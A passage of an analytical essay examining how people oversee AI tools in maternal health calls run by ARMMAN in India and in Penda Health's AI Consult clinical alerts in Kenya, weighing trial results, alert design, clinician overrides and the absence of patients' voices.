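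The follow-up, *Beyond Listenership* (2025), covered 34,453 women in three cohorts and used the newer model. Health workers telephoned women from both groups around three months after their due dates, without knowing who had received an AI-chosen call. In the first two cohorts, three answers stood out:

| Answer | No call | AI-chosen call | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium tablets after the birth | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
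| Still taking iron tablets after the birth | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| Gave the expected answer on the baby's birth weight | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

The calcium and iron results would be valuable if they held up, since both tablets help women recover from pregnancy. *Making every call count*, Tambe and Taneja's public account for Google, reports that the called women were about 28% more likely to take calcium and 22% more likely to take iron. These relative increases amount to five or six more women in every hundred taking the tablets, and about 70 in every hundred of the called women still weren't taking them.

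Even these gains warrant caution. The survey analysis covered 22 questions, so one or two results might look significant by chance, and none of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for this. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The called group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group had no such filter and may have contained more women who were hard to reach. Because the comparison group got no calls, the study can't show that the AI's choice of women mattered.

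The marking scheme for the birth weight question counts an answer as correct if the mother says her baby weighed 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who accurately reported 2.2 would be marked wrong. In a separate question, 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The called women's higher score on birth weight may therefore mean that fewer of them had small babies, which would be good news if the calls caused it, but it isn't clear evidence that they knew more.

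### Messages to bereaved families

These figures show little about what happened during the calls. The best source on that is *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), for which Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues spent six weeks with the programme in Mumbai in 2022. They conducted 24 interviews and two focus groups, and watched people work for about 90 hours. The paper uses the pseudonyms "HealthNGO" for ARMMAN, "TechOrg" for Google and "mCare" for mMitra, but ARMMAN's *Research, Monitoring and Evaluation Model* lists it among the charity's own studies. The research team included people from both organisations who had helped to build and run the system, so the study wasn't independent, but the team was frank about the system's problems.

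The worst of these was that families were still getting recorded messages after a miscarriage, an abortion or a death. One hospital supervisor, whose job included calling people on SAHELI's list, was telling a man about the service when he asked her to stop the messages. His wife had died giving birth to their child, but the messages had kept coming because the number was his. He cried, and the supervisor could say little. She told the researchers, "Our job is just to listen."

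Families could leave the programme only by ringing a particular number, and ARMMAN would then phone back to confirm. It sent a monthly text to remind them of this option. Many women struggled to use the system, and a grieving family might not think to use it. A programme caller who heard about a death could apologise, offer some comfort and, if the family agreed, stop the messages at once.

SAHELI had no data on deaths. The listening records could show that a woman had stopped listening, but staff had to talk to her to find out why. ARMMAN's staff came to value the calls partly for this reason. They made these calls within three months of enrolment, which helped them learn of miscarriages sooner. Deaths at birth or in infancy often happen later, but some could be discovered through a separate round of calls around the 37th week of pregnancy, when women were asked whether they had given birth.

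The programme's measures of success could not have revealed this harm. A bereaved husband who listened to a message for 31 seconds would count as an engaged mother. The health survey would also have missed him, because interviewers did not complete it if the woman had lost a pregnancy or was unavailable. Ismail and colleagues don't estimate how many families were affected. The callers discovered the problem by talking to people, and could fix it one family at a time.

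### Women who never answer

Some women were never on the list. According to Verma and colleagues, SAHELI left out anyone who had not listened to a message for six weeks. The ethnography describes a narrower rule, which excluded only those who had never answered a call. Both accounts give much the same reason, which is that many of these numbers were wrong or out of service and health workers have too little time to spend on them. Unanswered calls also discouraged the callers, one of whom complained during a shift that none of hers were connecting.

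But a silent phone can also belong to a woman who has run out of credit, lives where the signal is poor, or has a husband who takes the phone to work. Ismail and colleagues note that such problems are more common among the most marginalised women, whom everyone involved agreed the programme needed to reach. The rule treated these women's phones like wrong numbers. It may also have excluded some bereaved mothers, since a woman who hung up on every message for six weeks after losing her baby would no longer qualify for the call that could stop the messages.

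ARMMAN's staff discussed cancelling the messages to silent numbers but decided to keep sending them unless someone had opted out, because a woman might want the information but have no access to the phone. Continuing the messages hurts bereaved families, but ARMMAN can't tell from the call logs alone which silent numbers are theirs, and stopping the messages would cut off women who have no phone of their own.

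Checking numbers before giving them to callers would help, and the developers were considering an automatic dialler to test whether each phone still rang. ARMMAN had also started asking women to place a missed call when they registered, which catches wrong numbers. Neither step helps a woman whose husband carries the phone. One team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40% of the calls. Callers asked these husbands when they would be home, or persuaded them to record the messages and play them to their wives later.

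The same problem could partly explain why C ranks last in the invented example. SAHELI estimates the benefit of a call from ARMMAN's past calls, which call centre staff made during fixed working hours. If C's husband has the phone all day, daytime calls will seem to do her almost no good. Hospital supervisors, who often phoned in the evening and had usually met the women in person, got more answers. An evening call from someone C remembers might raise her chance of listening to 0.25 instead of 0.08. Her gain would then be 0.20, which would put her second, ahead of A.

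Some women may be hard to help by phone at any hour. If ten calls to women like B persuade three to start listening again, and ten calls to women like C persuade almost none, it is hard to justify calling C first just because she is worse off. A visit from a community health worker might do more for her, but a system that only decides whom to phone can't recommend one. Nobody will consider a visit for C unless the programme keeps track of the women it has given up phoning.

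### Who defined success

The most important human judgement came before the model made any recommendation. Subject experts at ARMMAN and the researchers decided to count a woman as engaged if she listened to one message a week for more than 30 seconds, when the average message lasts about a minute. This choice is sensible in some ways, since the phone company records call lengths automatically and asking women what they had learned would be slow and expensive. However, call length doesn't show who was listening. The measure also gives equal weight to a frightened first-time mother and a mother of three who already knows the information. Some callers told Ismail and colleagues that experienced mothers often felt they didn't need the messages.

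ARMMAN's staff also corrected the model in ways that would have been difficult for outsiders. The first version allowed a repeat call after three weeks. In pilot tests, 30% of women who had stopped listening started again after a first call, but only 20% did after a repeat call three weeks later. The researchers and ARMMAN's experts therefore extended the gap to 12 weeks, which freed calls for women who hadn't had one. Health workers explained that strange spikes in the data came from network failures, and the team removed the affected records before training the model. Another time, the system performed badly because ARMMAN had changed the format of its database.

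People had much less influence over the weekly list. Verma and colleagues report that the system ran from end to end with no manual intervention. ARMMAN and the researchers reviewed it regularly, and the charity could presumably have stopped using it, so in Baum and Laux's terms its managers held a switch. The callers received a list of names and had to try each woman up to three times. They could see her age, stage of pregnancy and the results of earlier calls, but had no explanation of why she was on the list. Neither account describes a way for a caller to add someone. A hospital supervisor who was worried about a woman could talk to her at her next hospital visit, but couldn't move her up the ranking.

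Hiding the reasons had some advantages. ARMMAN wanted callers to treat every woman alike, and a caller who knew that the software rated a woman as a poor prospect might try less hard. The design also left callers free to run the conversation as they saw fit. Ismail and colleagues suggest showing callers more about a woman's listening, which could make their work easier, but they warn of automation bias.

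The division of labour worked well for people the callers reached, but nobody was as well placed to notice a mistake about those left off the list. If SAHELI wrongly gave a woman a low score, no caller would see her name, and she wouldn't complain because she wouldn't know the list existed.

### The decision not to interview mothers

Ismail and colleagues joined field staff on visits to three mothers, who answered a survey about mMitra, but chose not to interview the mothers about SAHELI. ARMMAN had deliberately kept the AI in the background. Women dealt only with human callers, and the calls resembled others the charity already made, so the researchers reasoned that the women had no experience of the AI to describe.

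This is a fair argument for a study of how staff work with an AI system. Researchers would have had to explain the ranking to each woman before asking her opinion of it, and poor women with small babies have little time. Some might also have worried when they learned that a computer was tracking how long they listened, and left a programme that was helping them. Callers spoke to many women every week and could pass on what they heard. They reported that bereaved families were getting the messages, without any researcher having to question those families.

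The argument is much weaker as a reason to leave mothers out of decisions about the system, because an AI can affect people who never interact with it. A parent in Chicago would never interact with the language model that sent the lead kits elsewhere. SAHELI's choices matter most to the women it passes over, and the callers can't speak for those women because they don't ring them. If women would be alarmed to learn that ARMMAN tracks their listening, the charity ought to know that too.

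Interviewers also wouldn't have needed to mention AI. They could have asked a woman whether she still wanted the messages, who had the phone in the evening, and what ARMMAN should do when someone stopped listening. They could also have asked whether first-time mothers should come before others, or whether women who are hard to reach deserve extra attempts even if this means fewer listeners overall. The answers could have changed the 30-second target, the six-week rule and how women leave the programme. Thirty interviews would have cost little compared with a system that makes 1,000 calls a week, but the researchers would have needed to find some of the women through clinics or home visits, not only by phone.

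The 2021 trial collected no feedback from the women, but ARMMAN later followed up with 306 people who had received a call a year before, of whom 134 remembered it. About half of those said they had listened more after learning about the programme, and 22% said the call had not really helped. Four answered "Have not asked my wife", so the survey had evidently reached some husbands too. ARMMAN asked whether the call had worked but gave nobody a say in who should be called.

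### Schooling, income and caste

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less schooling and lower incomes. To check whether it did, Verma and colleagues compared the women it selected with everyone enrolled. Women with no formal education made up 5.5% of those selected and 2.8% of those enrolled, so they were about twice as likely as average to get a call. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those selected and around 30% of those enrolled.

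It is somewhat reassuring that, on these figures, SAHELI favoured women with less education and without their own phones, since a ranking by expected benefit could easily have done the opposite. But this preference came from the data and wasn't built into the model's objective, so a retrained model might not have it. Verma and colleagues identify this as future work. And if ARMMAN could call about one woman in five, most women without schooling would get no call even at double that rate.

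The income figures are less reliable. Ismail and colleagues found that most hospital supervisors estimated a woman's income by asking about her husband's job, or guessed it from her manner, schooling or type of phone, instead of asking her what it was. The model used these estimates to rank the women, and the check on whether the ranking was fair used them too. A supervisor who overestimated the income of well-dressed women would have distorted both, and the check could not have detected the error. ARMMAN has since changed the form to record the husband's occupation instead of income.

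The check could not cover caste or religion, which strongly affect access to health care in India, because ARMMAN chose not to record them for mMitra. The staff had good reasons, since other people in a crowded hospital might overhear the answers, the question might put women off joining, and somebody could misuse the data. But schooling, language and income can all be related to caste or religion, so a model that uses them may still disadvantage a group without its developers being able to tell. Callers often worked out a woman's religion anyway. One said that she spoke Hindi to women with Muslim names and Marathi to the others.

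A voluntary survey of a small sample, conducted in private and kept separate from the women's programme records, could test for such gaps without recording everyone's caste in a database. ARMMAN now says it will break down its results by caste, class, religion, age and tribal status.

Comparing selected women with enrolled women also does not show who answered. If women without schooling are more likely to share a phone, they could make up 5.5% of the list but a much smaller share of the conversations. More useful figures would be how many women in each group spoke to a health worker, how many were ruled out as unreachable, and how many listened more afterwards.

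### After SAHELI

The team originally expected SAHELI to serve a million women by the end of 2023. *Decisions and Deployment*, from April 2026, puts the number served at over 350,000 and describes a five-year project that ended in the summer of 2025. It doesn't report whether ARMMAN kept the software running after that. The mMitra programme continues, and ARMMAN's *Q2 FY 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2025) announced its expansion to five hospitals in Pune. mMitra was once active in nine states, but ARMMAN now calls it an "urban sandbox", a place to test ideas for Kilkari, a much larger government service.

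Kilkari has reached more than 60 million women and children over the past decade, and it automatically drops women who repeatedly fail to pick up. Lalan, Verma and colleagues developed another bandit system to reduce these losses, described in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*. Tambe and Taneja describe a newer model that learns when each woman is likely to answer and times her messages accordingly. In a pilot with about 17,500 participants in Odisha, it raised the share of calls answered by up to 12% at certain times of day. Choosing a time is ethically easier than choosing a person, because one woman can get her message in the evening without another losing hers. It also directly addresses the problem of shared phones, which SAHELI's ranking could not.

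Some Indian women now talk to AI systems directly, so the ethnographers' reason for not interviewing women no longer applies everywhere. More than 1,300 women in Mumbai have used a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant care in Hindi and Marathi, according to ARMMAN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered Chatbot Launched to Provide 24/7 Health Support to Women*. In Madhya Pradesh's Shahdol district, an AI system called Matru Saathi phones women with high-risk pregnancies, asks about their health and alerts a medical officer if something is wrong.

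ABP Live's *AI-Based 'Matru Saathi' Helps Reduce Maternal, Infant Deaths in Madhya Pradesh's Shahdol* reports that maternal deaths in the district between January and November were 52.8% lower than in the same period a year earlier. It is too early to credit the AI with much of this, because health workers were already tracking these pregnancies by phone and the published results for Matru Saathi cover only 17 days in November. Staff treated or managed 885 of the 978 health problems it flagged in that time. It also made 8,707 attempts to reach 3,649 women and got through to 1,669. Someone may have to visit each of the other 1,980 to find out whether she is ill, has changed her number or can't answer because her husband has the phone.

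## Clinicians checking AI advice in Kenyan clinics

ARMMAN's callers received a list of names without reasons and couldn't change who was on it. Clinical officers at Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, have far more power over their system, AI Consult. It gives a reason for each suggestion, and the officers may reject any of them. They have also examined the patient, so they can compare the advice with their own evidence. Penda's clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records, and their main shortage is of doctors. If a human check on AI advice works in any low-resource setting, it should work in clinics like these.

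### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to send a patient's notes to a language model for feedback. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, followed its use for eight months and spoke to 42 staff. The share of visits in which clinicians used it rose from 4% to 47%. Many didn't press the button when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness in a safety tool because clinicians who are confident but wrong see no reason to ask for help.

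Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Staff were more critical in interviews, describing advice to use drugs that aren't available in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. Some advice on fluids for dehydration and medicines for diabetes differed from the Kenyan protocol, and the model could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Seven people said they had been sceptical at first or had feared the software would replace them.

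For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) recruited Kenyan physicians to review 1,469 of these consultations. The physicians thought that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines but that 115, or 7.8%, contained harmful recommendations. Some of the errors should be obvious to any local clinician. For example, the model treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but such readings are normal in Nairobi because the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

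Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, while clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may come from how the reviewers counted. To act on good advice, a clinician usually had to change her notes. But when the researchers audited the harmful recommendations rated most serious, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing, without even reading the advice, could then appear to have followed it. The more reliable finding is that clinicians often kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model, as they did in 362 consultations.

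The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes one of the main fields in the record (the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the model checks everything written so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she may leave her plan unchanged.

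In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is a gate, since the model's suggestions reach the patient only if she changes the plan. A busy clinical officer who clicks past a pop-up therefore keeps good AI recommendations from the patient. The usual worry about human review is that inattention lets bad ones through, as when a busy official signs every list.

### Clinicians reshape the alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing changed the second version. Penda's developers first considered running the model only when a patient was about to leave the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back in front of the patient. So the developers moved the check to run whenever the clinician left a field. But acknowledging a red alert counted as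 leaving a field, so it set off another check, which could produce another red alert. Testers got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups until engineers changed the rule.

Penda took longer to decide what should trigger a red alert. It included missing vital signs, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much longer histories than Penda's clinicians normally take, and people who see too many alerts stop reading them. Penda therefore raised the threshold for red alerts. It added the yellow bell for problems that didn't justify an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians had been pausing to see whether an alert was coming.

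Other problems appeared only with real patients. Penda staff who sat in at every clinic noticed that responses were arriving too late to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Feedback from surveys and online discussions helped stop the model from recommending tests that Penda didn't have. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

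This is co-design with professionals. Outside experts probably couldn't have done it, because they wouldn't have guessed how embarrassing it is to reverse a plan. The thresholds are also ethical choices, since they determine which risks justify interrupting a consultation and which ones a tired clinician may miss.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda then gave the tool to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, from the end of January to mid-April 2025. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

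In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In every hundred visits, between five and six fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error. By implication, the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool and in nearly half of those with it.

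There are reasons to be cautious about the study's results. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). More than 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call eight days after their visit. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

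The colours were informative but not reliable. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the model's last verdict on treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. A clinician who takes a green tick as proof that the plan is sound will often be wrong, and she will see no pop-up warning her of the error.

### Ignored alerts and two deaths

In the first month, red alerts made little difference. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. It also ran the tool silently in the comparison group, where clinicians could not see the alerts. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them.

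Penda responded by having respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and by showing each clinician her own rate and her rank among her peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group during the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% lower in the main period. AI Consult's benefit therefore depended heavily on people persuading clinicians to use it. The median visit was also longer, at 16 minutes in the AI group and 13 in the comparison group. A clinician seeing 20 patients a day would need about an extra hour.

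Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate is risky because it counts every rejected alert as a failure, even when the clinician was right to reject it. One clinician complained that prescribing an injection brought up a red alert even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who rightly gives the injection anyway gets a worse score. She could improve her score by prescribing an oral drug the patient can't keep down, or by rewording the notes until the alert goes away. The ranking may thus train clinicians into automation bias, which experiments with health workers have measured directly. Penda could avoid this by having a senior clinician check a sample of rejected alerts and leaving the justified rejections out of the score.

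During the rollout, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, two of them about patients who died. Korom and colleagues write that both deaths were potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult, but the details don't support the conclusion that a clinician dismissed a warning in each case.

The first patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the comparison group and couldn't see them. The second patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the model recommended checking the breathing again and giving oxygen. This clinician was in the AI group, but the death happened early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen and Penda wasn't yet recording whether anyone had acknowledged them. It is unclear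 whether the clinician saw the warnings.

It is also uncertain whether the alerts would have saved either patient. About four in ten visits in the comparison group ended with a hidden red alert, and an alert looks much more decisive after a patient has died. There were also too many hidden alerts for a supervisor to follow up each one as it happened. But Penda might have been able to choose a short list of the most dangerous combinations, such as low oxygen in an infant, and have the software notify a senior clinician whichever group the patient was in. This would have made the comparison slightly less clear. Running an AI system silently is usually the cautious way to test it, but when it is tested during real visits, warnings can go unread until afterwards.

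None of the 12 safety reports described AI advice that created a new danger. In three cases in the AI group, the tool failed to help. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug that was unsafe for her, and the model didn't suggest an alternative. Safety reports include only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so others may have gone unrecorded.

### A trial with two answers

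Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues tested the second version in a separate randomised trial. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and followed 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

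Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an odds ratio of about 1.08. An odds ratio above 1 means that failure was more likely with the tool, and one below 1 means that it was less likely. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. Officers were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, but this didn't balance the number of patients within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to come back, the group with more of those patients will have more failures even if the software has no effect. An invented example with two clinics shows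 how this can reverse the result.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from Clinic X, where failures are common. The adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic and the individual officer, so it makes a fairer comparison. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since each clinic had few failures and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

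The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't show that the tool worked. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that gives advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes an estimate from Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer than failures, at 14 patients with the tool and 17 without, so the trial could easily have missed a small increase or decrease in serious harm.

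Two weeks is also a short time over which to judge the outcome of a visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told the broadcaster about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Without the alert, his fever and stuffy nose might well have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success even if the defect had been missed.

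The panel of physicians did rate the AI group's notes more highly. In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a higher rating with AI Consult were 74% greater for the diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models should give fewer bad suggestions, but they won't help much if clinicians don't act on their alerts.

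### A thousand red alerts

A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, judging the advice, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's response was justified.

| What the panel judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | Definitely safe and appropriate 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| The clinician's response | Followed fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
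| Whether the response was justified | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The panel judged 91.8% of the advice good and 4.2% bad to some degree, yet clinicians followed only a fifth of it completely. They rejected 232 of the 1,000 alerts outright. Because the panel rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, it must have judged at least 150 of the rejected alerts safe and appropriate.

In at least 289 of the 716 responses that the panel thought unjustified, however, the clinician followed part of the advice rather than rejecting it outright. Clinicians rejected the advice in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so even if all of those responses were unjustified, the other 289 must have been partial compliance. Clinicians might follow part of the advice for very different reasons. One might order the test that an alert recommends but not change the prescription, because she expects the result the same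 afternoon. Another might fix whichever item is quickest so that she can move on to the next patient.

A human check is useful if people reject bad advice more often than good. If clinicians had chosen at random which 232 alerts to reject, they would have stopped about 10 of the 42 unsafe ones and lost about 213 of the 918 good ones. A real check has to do considerably better than this to justify blocking good advice. The two kinds of mistake also differ morally. If a clinician rejects good advice, her patient gets the care she would have given without AI, but if she accepts bad advice, the AI may have caused a harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. So clinicians can reasonably be somewhat more reluctant to accept AI advice than the accuracy figures alone would justify.

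This defence has limits, because a clinician who receives a warning that a child's oxygen is low, unlike one who never received it, has a responsibility to the patient to consider it. She is using her judgement if she reads the warning, disagrees and treats the child as she thinks best, but not if she closes the pop-up unread, even though the programme still has a human in the loop.

The trial's figures can't separate these cases because they record what clinicians did, not why. Interviews by Obong'o and colleagues, though about the earlier version, suggest several reasons. A clinician may reject a suggestion because the clinic can't do the recommended test or because the suggestion conflicts with the national protocol, and either may be sensible. She may also reject it because she is overconfident, or because earlier irrelevant suggestions have made her trust the tool less. Each reason calls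 for a different remedy. For example, developers should fix the prompt if the tool suggests unavailable tests, while an overconfident clinician needs coaching.

Whenever clinicians leave a red alert unresolved, Penda could ask them to choose a reason from a short list, such as "not available", "patient declined" or "I disagree". This would take a few seconds each time. Some people would just click the first option, but a weekly look at the answers would still separate faults in the AI from faults in the way people use it. The trial didn't test AI acting alone, so it doesn't show that sound alerts should take effect without a clinician's approval. Without that approval, there would have been no one to stop the 42 unsafe alerts.

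### Whether the panel is a fair standard

These findings depend on how well the panel judged the cases. The panel's six members had each practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years, so they knew the local diseases and guidelines far better than most of the raters in the 2025 study. But they judged written records and hadn't met the patients. If a woman told the clinical officer that she couldn't afford a test, and the officer didn't write this down, a justified decision to skip the test would look careless. The AI also had only the notes, so it and the panel may have agreed partly because both lacked the same information.

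*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 21 community health extension workers, who saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. Neither plan took effect. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the two plans without being told which was which.

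The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions in more than half. The physicians who had met the patients saw little improvement, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed, but they included more tests of no clinical use.

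For 59 of these patients, academic doctors in Kano also compared the plans, using only the written notes. They thought the AI's feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 people put the reduction at only four points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had recommended more care. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term dangers, or the physicians in the clinic may have had a better idea of which patients would manage to keep up the treatment.

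The comparison is a serious reason to doubt reviews based only on notes, though it doesn't show who was right. The researchers chose those 59 cases because the physicians had rated them as especially harmful or had seen a big difference between the plans, so they aren't typical. Physicians who meet the patient also make mistakes. Those in Kano, like the health workers, failed to order tests for most of the patients who were found by laboratory testing to have anaemia or a urinary infection.

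The experiment also gives a rare measure of how well people filter AI advice. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Penda's clinical officers have more clinical responsibility and a different tool, so they may filter better. But the Kano results show that people can reject a lot of advice without being good at telling which advice to reject.

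The Kenyan panel's figure of 71.6% probably overstates how often clinicians were wrong, because clinicians don't always record their good reasons for not following advice. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations are seldom wrong but that only about half are helpful, so a panel could reasonably rate advice as safe and appropriate even if the clinician had no use for it. Still, unrecorded reasons can't explain everything. During the 2025 rollout, the share of visits left in red fell by about half within weeks of the coaching, and patients' circumstances can't have changed that quickly. Unless clinicians were mostly rewording their notes, they had ignored many of the earlier alerts for no good reason.

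A fairer review would give the panel more than the notes. For a small sample of rejected alerts, a researcher could ask the clinician the same day why she rejected the alert, and phone the patient to ask what the two of them had discussed. If the panel judged each case before and after seeing these answers, Penda would learn how many decisions that seemed unjustified had a good explanation.

### What patients could have judged

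Patients had no part in this checking. They learned during the trial's consent process that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but they never saw its advice, and nobody told them whether their own clinician was using it. Agweyu and colleagues, who describe local researchers and clinicians as co-designers of the trial, later presented the results to Penda's managers, the Ministry of Health and other local stakeholders. An independent safety board could recommend stopping the trial. Patients could decline to take part, but the report describes no role for them in designing the alerts or reviewing the advice.

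Some of the reasons for this are good. A patient can't tell whether a dose is right, and a red box on the screen could frighten someone who is already ill. The trial also had to keep patients from knowing which group they were in, because knowing might have changed what they reported on the phone. But a patient has information that neither the clinician nor the panel can get from the record.

Cost is the most obvious example. In the 2025 study, patients paid cash for more than four in ten visits. Antibiotics alone cost an average of nearly four dollars per patient in the trial, and another test adds to the bill. A patient who can't pay for both the test and the medicine may want to know which matters more. She knows which drug made her sick last time, whether she can take tablets that cause drowsiness before a night shift, and whether anyone can look after her children if she goes to hospital.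 Even a medically sound referral may fail because she can't afford the journey.

Patients can also correct the notes. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult couldn't have helped, because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. The patient or a parent may have known the missing details. Reading the main points back to them would take less than a minute and would give both the clinician and the model better information.

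The timing of the alerts makes patients less likely to be involved in these decisions. Penda moved the alerts earlier so that clinicians wouldn't have to reverse a plan in front of the patient. This made the advice easier to act on, but it also means that clinicians usually resolve any disagreement with the software before the patient hears about it. That is fine when the disagreement is about a dangerous drug. But if the AI recommends a hospital referral, the clinician would rather wait a day, and both options are medically reasonable, the choice depends on what the patient can manage and how much risk she will accept. She should hear about both options, whether or not the clinician mentions that one came from a computer.

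The trial's satisfaction survey can't replace any of this. Research assistants asked patients on the day of their visit whether the clinician had dealt with their concerns, been thorough and explained the next steps, and whether they would recommend the clinic. Among the 826 patients who completed the survey, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation was the right length. These results are useful because the scores would probably have dropped if the alerts had made clinicians distracted or abrupt.

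But the patients were rating the consultation rather than the advice. Most wouldn't yet have known whether the medicine worked, what side effects it had or whether they could pay for the next packet. In *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the University of Birmingham quotes one of the researchers as saying that AI can fit into clinical work "without undermining patient trust". The survey supports this only for a tool that patients can't see. It doesn't show what they would think if they knew that their clinician had followed or overridden a red alert.

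Satisfaction scores can even be higher for worse care. In the 2025 study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards if physicians reviewing their notes found an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if they found only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people were happier when they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that relied on satisfaction scores might therefore hand out more antibiotics. Patients are poor judges of whether an antibiotic will work against a virus, and a rating of the whole visit combines that judgement with others they can make well.

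More specific questions would avoid the problem. The researchers already phoned every patient on days 3 and 14, so they could have asked about side effects and whether the patient had bought all the medicine, finished it and gone to the hospital as advised, and if not, why not. The answers would be especially useful when the clinician had rejected a red alert, because the patient may be the only person who can say whether the rejected advice was feasible.

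## Community health workers and AI advice

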